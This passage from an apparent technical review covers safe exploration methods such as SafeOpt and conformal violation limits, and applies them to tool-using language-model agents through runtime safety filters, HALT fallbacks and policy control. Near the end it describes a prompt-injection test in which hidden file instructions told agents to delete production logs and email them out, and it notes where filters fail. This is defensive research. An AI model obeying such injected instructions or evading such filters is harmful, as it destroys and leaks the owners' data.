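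The method starts with records of patients on the standard treatment. It uses one part of the records to train a model that predicts the outcome and the other part to measure the model's errors. Suppose the second part has 99 patients and the user accepts an error probability ε of 5%. The method ranks the 99 errors and adds the 95th smallest to each new prediction. If the model predicts that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points and that error is 6, the upper bound on the reduction is 16 points. With a tolerance ω of 5 points, the new drug counts as safe for this patient if it lowers blood pressure by at least 11 points.

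Some violations go unnoticed because the upper bound is sometimes too low. To make room for them, the method gives SAFE-BOCP a stricter limit:

α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε)

For α = 5% and ε = 1%, α′ is about 4%. If four quantities are estimated with ε = 1% each, α′ is only about 1%. One of the paper's examples, a blood-pressure study, has α = 1%, so ε = 0.5% would make α′ about 0.5%. Since SAFE-BOCP always has to allow more than one unsafe trial, the study would then need at least about 200 patients.

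The paper's theorem is worded as a guarantee for each trial, but its proof relies on SAFE-BOCP's result, which covers only the average over the run. The theorem also assumes that the records are representative of the new patients or that the method can reweight them correctly. If the study's hospital has older patients than the one that supplied the records, the method gives more weight to the older patients in the records, and the guarantee weakens if those weights are wrong.

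Avery and colleagues tested the method on the reactor simulator, where they could compute the missing outcomes, and on film ratings. Violations stayed below the limit in both. Most of the violations the algorithm counted weren't real, because the upper bound is deliberately high. A version given the missing outcomes came closer to the limit, and unrestricted optimization far exceeded it. With a small tolerance, the method often fell back on the standard treatment. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone isn't enough for most high-risk applications, such as medicine.

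### Cheap failures and permanent harm

Allowing failures can make optimization faster. In the pendulum experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the constrained method needed at least 92 fewer trials than GoSafe in one run and 102 fewer in the other, or about 9 and 15 fewer for each time it dropped the pole. The constrained method is faster overall if setting the pole upright again takes less time than nine trials.

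Supporters of a limited violation rate can also argue that it relies on assumptions that are easier to meet. SafeOpt's guarantee of no unsafe trials depends on a norm bound that few engineers can supply, whereas SAFE-BOCP's 10% limit needs only a safe seed and reliable safety readings. SafeCtrlBO broke a threshold in 7.8% of its motor trials, so a stated 10% limit would have described that search far better than a claim of safety.

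A limit on the violation rate is less suitable when harm can't be undone. In runs of 100 trials, whole-run safety with δ = 0.1 and a violation rate of 10% both allow up to ten unsafe trials per run on average. Whole-run safety keeps at least 90% of runs free of unsafe trials, though the others may have many, while the rate limit allows ten in every run. If the first crash destroys the quadrotor, it survives at least nine runs in ten under whole-run safety, but the rate limit doesn't ensure that it survives any. For patients, an average can also hide who is harmed, because a 1% violation rate allows all the violations to fall on the same small group.

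A single search can apply different safety rules to different constraints. A minimum score that exists only to avoid wasting trials can have a generous budget for violations or a conformal limit. A limit on current or speed that protects the machine should have whole-run safety.

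## Lessons for general learning agents

Each SafeOpt trial tests one setting on a system that earlier trials left unchanged. A general learning agent, such as an assistant built on a language model, can read files, send emails and change databases through "tool calls", which are commands that the model writes and other software carries out. Unlike a SafeOpt trial, each call changes the situation in which the assistant chooses the next one, and nobody can list in advance everything the assistant might do.

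*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calls safe exploration one of the most studied problems in AI safety, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It groups SafeOpt with methods that limit risk by limiting how far a learner departs from known behaviour. The other parallels drawn here between SafeOpt and language-model agents are an interpretation and don't come from the papers.

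### When an action changes the world

Sui and colleagues left state-changing actions out of SafeOpt to get "simpler algorithms with stronger guarantees". They note that a safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) may not exist in the more general problem that includes such actions. The StageOpt paper lists the static environment as a limitation and suggests safe reinforcement learning as a next step.

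Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already proposed recoverability as an alternative to a threshold. A policy is safe at level p if an agent recalled at a random time T could still get home:

P(the agent can return from S_T to s₀) ≥ p

Here S_T is the state at the time of recall and s₀ is the home state. The probability also covers the agent's uncertainty about where its actions lead. The definition doesn't require a safety score.

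Under this definition, safety is a property of policies rather than single actions. Suppose that each crossing of a patch of ice carries a 2% risk of a fall from which a robot can't recover. If the required chance of return is 95%, a policy that crosses twice is safe, with a 96% chance, but one that crosses three times is not, with 94%, although both use the same action in the same place. The agent must also know the way back. If a valley has two exits and only one leads home, an agent that can't tell them apart shouldn't enter, even though a return path certainly exists.

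Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, but it makes the agent more cautious. In one grid example, the stricter condition doubled the estimated probability of failure.

They also simulated a rover on Martian terrain that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell by 3,214. It fell by 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and by 35,975 at 0.70. At a level of 1.0, the rover could not explore at all.

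*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes (2016)* extends SafeOpt's approach to agents that move between states. As Kim and colleagues explain, such methods require not only that a new state meet the safety threshold, but also that the agent can reach it without passing through an unsafe state and can return. GoSafe's backup policies serve a similar purpose within a single trial. The 2016 algorithm covers only finite problems in which each action has one fixed result.

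Recoverability is harder to apply in an open environment. An assistant can't unsend an email, so a strict recoverability rule would forbid sending any. The same rule might allow a painful pulse from a spinal electrode, because the patient recovers. Someone has to decide which changes the rule should cover.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes actions that greatly change an agent's ability to pursue other goals. It combines this penalty with a conformal method that limits long-run risk. Like the conformal limit on SafeOpt's violation rate, this limit still allows individual harmful actions.

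### A safe policy or a way to stop

An agent can start from a policy with an acceptable record instead of a safe seed. Prinster and colleagues start from a policy whose average loss is at most a tolerance α, such as an earlier version of the system. This is easier to supply than SafeOpt's seed because only the average loss is limited, so the policy is allowed to cause harm sometimes.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, place a filter between a language model and its tools. The filter always permits the HALT action, which ends the task and hands control to a person. A filter that permits only HALT meets any risk limit, but they call it "safe and useless".

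HALT is a good fallback only if, as assumed, stopping is safe in every state that isn't already unsafe. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant that drafts documents, but one that stops halfway through moving a company's records between two databases may leave both unusable.

Isolation is a weaker protection. It limits where an agent can act, but it doesn't specify a safe set of actions.

### Verdicts instead of measurements

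SafeOpt needs a measurement that shows how close a setting is to the threshold. Agents built on language models rarely provide one. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) treats safety as a yes-or-no verdict on a whole sequence of actions. Like the labels in safe active learning, such a verdict doesn't show when danger is near, and it doesn't identify the action that caused the harm.

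Conformal calibration can use yes-or-no verdicts, but the verdicts have to be correct. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models (2026)* notes that guarantees for open-ended text depend on a score that must detect errors in the text. When Prinster and colleagues limited the share of false claims in medical answers, they labeled each claim by checking it against a benchmark's reference answer, which isn't available for a new patient's question. *CORA (2026)* has the narrower target of keeping the rate of harmful actions that a phone-operating agent carries out under a limit set by the user.

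Baheri and Wei instead ask an engineer to describe the situation with yes-or-no facts, called predicates. In their file-system test, the predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has confirmation and has issued a destructive call. One route to harm is gaining write access before confirmation and then deleting files. This approach suits harms that an engineer can write down as a sequence of events.

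### Small changes in wording

SafeOpt can certify an untried setting because similar settings have similar effects. Text commands that differ by one word can have very different effects, as with "delete the test database" and "delete the production database". Baheri and Wei, like Prinster and colleagues, find ways to do without a Lipschitz constant for such actions.

Baheri and Wei don't generalize between actions at all. They estimate the outcome probabilities for each pair of a state and a type of tool call from logs of earlier tasks. If a call has two possible outcomes, n is the number of log entries used for each pair and R is the number of pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within

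√(ln(2R/δ)/(2n))

of the truth. With 96 pairs and δ = 0.05, the possible error is 0.03 for 4,000 entries and 0.32 for 40. For a pair with too few entries, the method allows any probabilities over the possible outcomes, so the filter blocks the call if it could lead to harm.

Prinster and colleagues limit how much more often a new policy may take an action than the safe policy does. For a limit c, the permitted policy is

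π_c(a) proportional to min(π_new(a), c·π_safe(a))

In this invented example, only action C causes harm:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Permitted, c = 5 | Permitted, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 20% | 23% |
| B | 9% | 15% | 60% | 68% |
| C | 1% | 80% | 20% | 9% |

The method estimates the risk of each permitted policy from the safe policy's records. If 10 of 1,000 records show action C, each of those 10 counts about 9.1 times at c = 2, so the estimated risk is 9.1%. The method also assumes that the next action will be harmful and gives it the largest possible weight, which raises the estimate to 9.9%. With a tolerance of 10%, c = 2 passes and c = 5 doesn't. The program starts from the most cautious limit and raises c until the estimate exceeds the tolerance.

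An action that the safe policy never takes has zero probability whatever the value of c, so the safe policy limits the search much as the seed limits SafeOpt to its reachable set.

In a test that imitates the design of biological molecules, a small language model without this control soon proposed infeasible sequences more than 80% of the time. Tolerances above 60% stabilized the search and slightly improved its results. A failure in this test only wasted an evaluation, so the results are better evidence that the method is efficient than that it is suitable where failures cause injury.

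### Guarantees without a Gaussian process

SafeOpt's promise fails if the GP is overconfident. Prinster and colleagues don't need a correct model of the reward or the harm. They prove that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how strongly the choice of c depends on any single record. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The theorem requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

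This guarantee is much weaker than safety throughout a whole run. It holds on average over situations and calibration data, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that it is less informative about an individual decision. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays stable, but an agent's own actions can change that mix.

Baheri and Wei's estimates don't need a GP either, but their certificate assumes that, given the predicates and the action, the rest of the agent's history doesn't affect what happens next. If that history can shift the outcome probabilities by up to η (the sum of the absolute differences), the certified risk over T calls can rise by up to T·η/2. For ten calls, η must stay below 0.01 to keep this increase under 0.05.

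Logs can hardly confirm such a small value. On a simulated grid where the history has no effect, the largest measured difference was 0.14, which is what chance would produce. The check did expose a bad set of predicates when Baheri and Wei removed the confirmation predicate. Four of the seven state–action pairs they could test then showed a dependence on the past. They stress that the check can show that a set of predicates is inadequate but can never prove that one is adequate.

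*SafeCommit (2026)* uses a test closer to SafeOpt's confidence band. It certifies an action only if the action is safe in every "world", or possible state of affairs, that remains plausible after calibration, just as SafeOpt certifies a setting only if it is safe for every function within the band. If the candidate worlds leave out the true one, the guarantee no longer applies, so the bound has to add the probability of that omission. In an open environment, that probability is as hard to know as SafeOpt's norm bound B.

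### Can the approach scale?

The main argument against applying SafeOpt to general agents is the size of the search space. SafeOpt-type algorithms struggle above about three parameters. The short sequences in the molecule test have 32 symbols, each chosen from 32 possibilities, which allows about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Without a useful notion of similarity between sequences, a safe set that grows trial by trial would never cover a meaningful share of them.

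The part of an agent that certifies safety can be separate from the part that optimizes. GoOSE already works as an add-on to other optimizers, and LoSBO's safe set doesn't depend on the GP that chooses the trials. Baheri and Wei's filter applies the same separation to language models, and it covers 96 pairs of states and calls regardless of the model's size.

For each state s, the program computes the worst risk with k calls left:

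V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a and plausible probabilities p of Σ p(s′)·V_{k−1}(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is 1 in unsafe states. The program starts with every call permitted and removes calls until the risk is within the limit, whereas SafeOpt starts from the seed and adds settings. Because the calculation assumes the worst possible controller, engineers can replace the model without redoing the calculation, as long as the tools and the environment stay the same.

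This generality makes the filter stricter than recoverability. If each call carries a 2% risk, ten calls carry a combined risk of about 18%. The filter has to allow for a controller that makes the call ten times, so it may forbid the call altogether under a 5% limit, although a policy that makes it twice would be safe. A predicate that counts the calls would solve this.

Baheri and Wei built the filter from 4,000 logged tasks of a scripted agent that never took a harmful route. They tested it on that agent and on language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In 39 of 150 tasks, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the share of tasks, for the language models in their least random mode.

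| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Successful, no filter | Successful, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The middle model succeeded more often with the filter because, after a blocked call, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. A simpler filter treated the logged frequencies as exact and certified zero risk, but a hostile controller caused harm in every repetition. This result supports SafeOpt's principle that an agent shouldn't treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

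The test has a small set of tools and one kind of attack, and the predicates already describe the routes to harm. In a real system, an agent could use a permitted write to create a script that deletes files later. If no predicate records this, the certificate is wrong. Adding predicates greatly increases the data needed. With 20 yes-or-no predicates and 50 types of call, there are about 52 million pairs of state and call, and the logs would never cover most of them. The certificate also applies to one task at a time, so at a 5% risk per task, 100 tasks could lead to an average of five harmful outcomes.

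The filter also doesn't deliberately expand its permitted set, as SafeOpt does. The filter's set comes from existing logs, and Baheri and Wei leave online tightening to future work. Prinster and colleagues add data from each new round, but they choose actions for reward rather than to certify other actions.

Certifying the interface is most credible for agents with few tools and a short list of irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions. The certificate does not cover harms that nobody can express as predicates, such as misleading advice, regardless of which model the filter is applied to.
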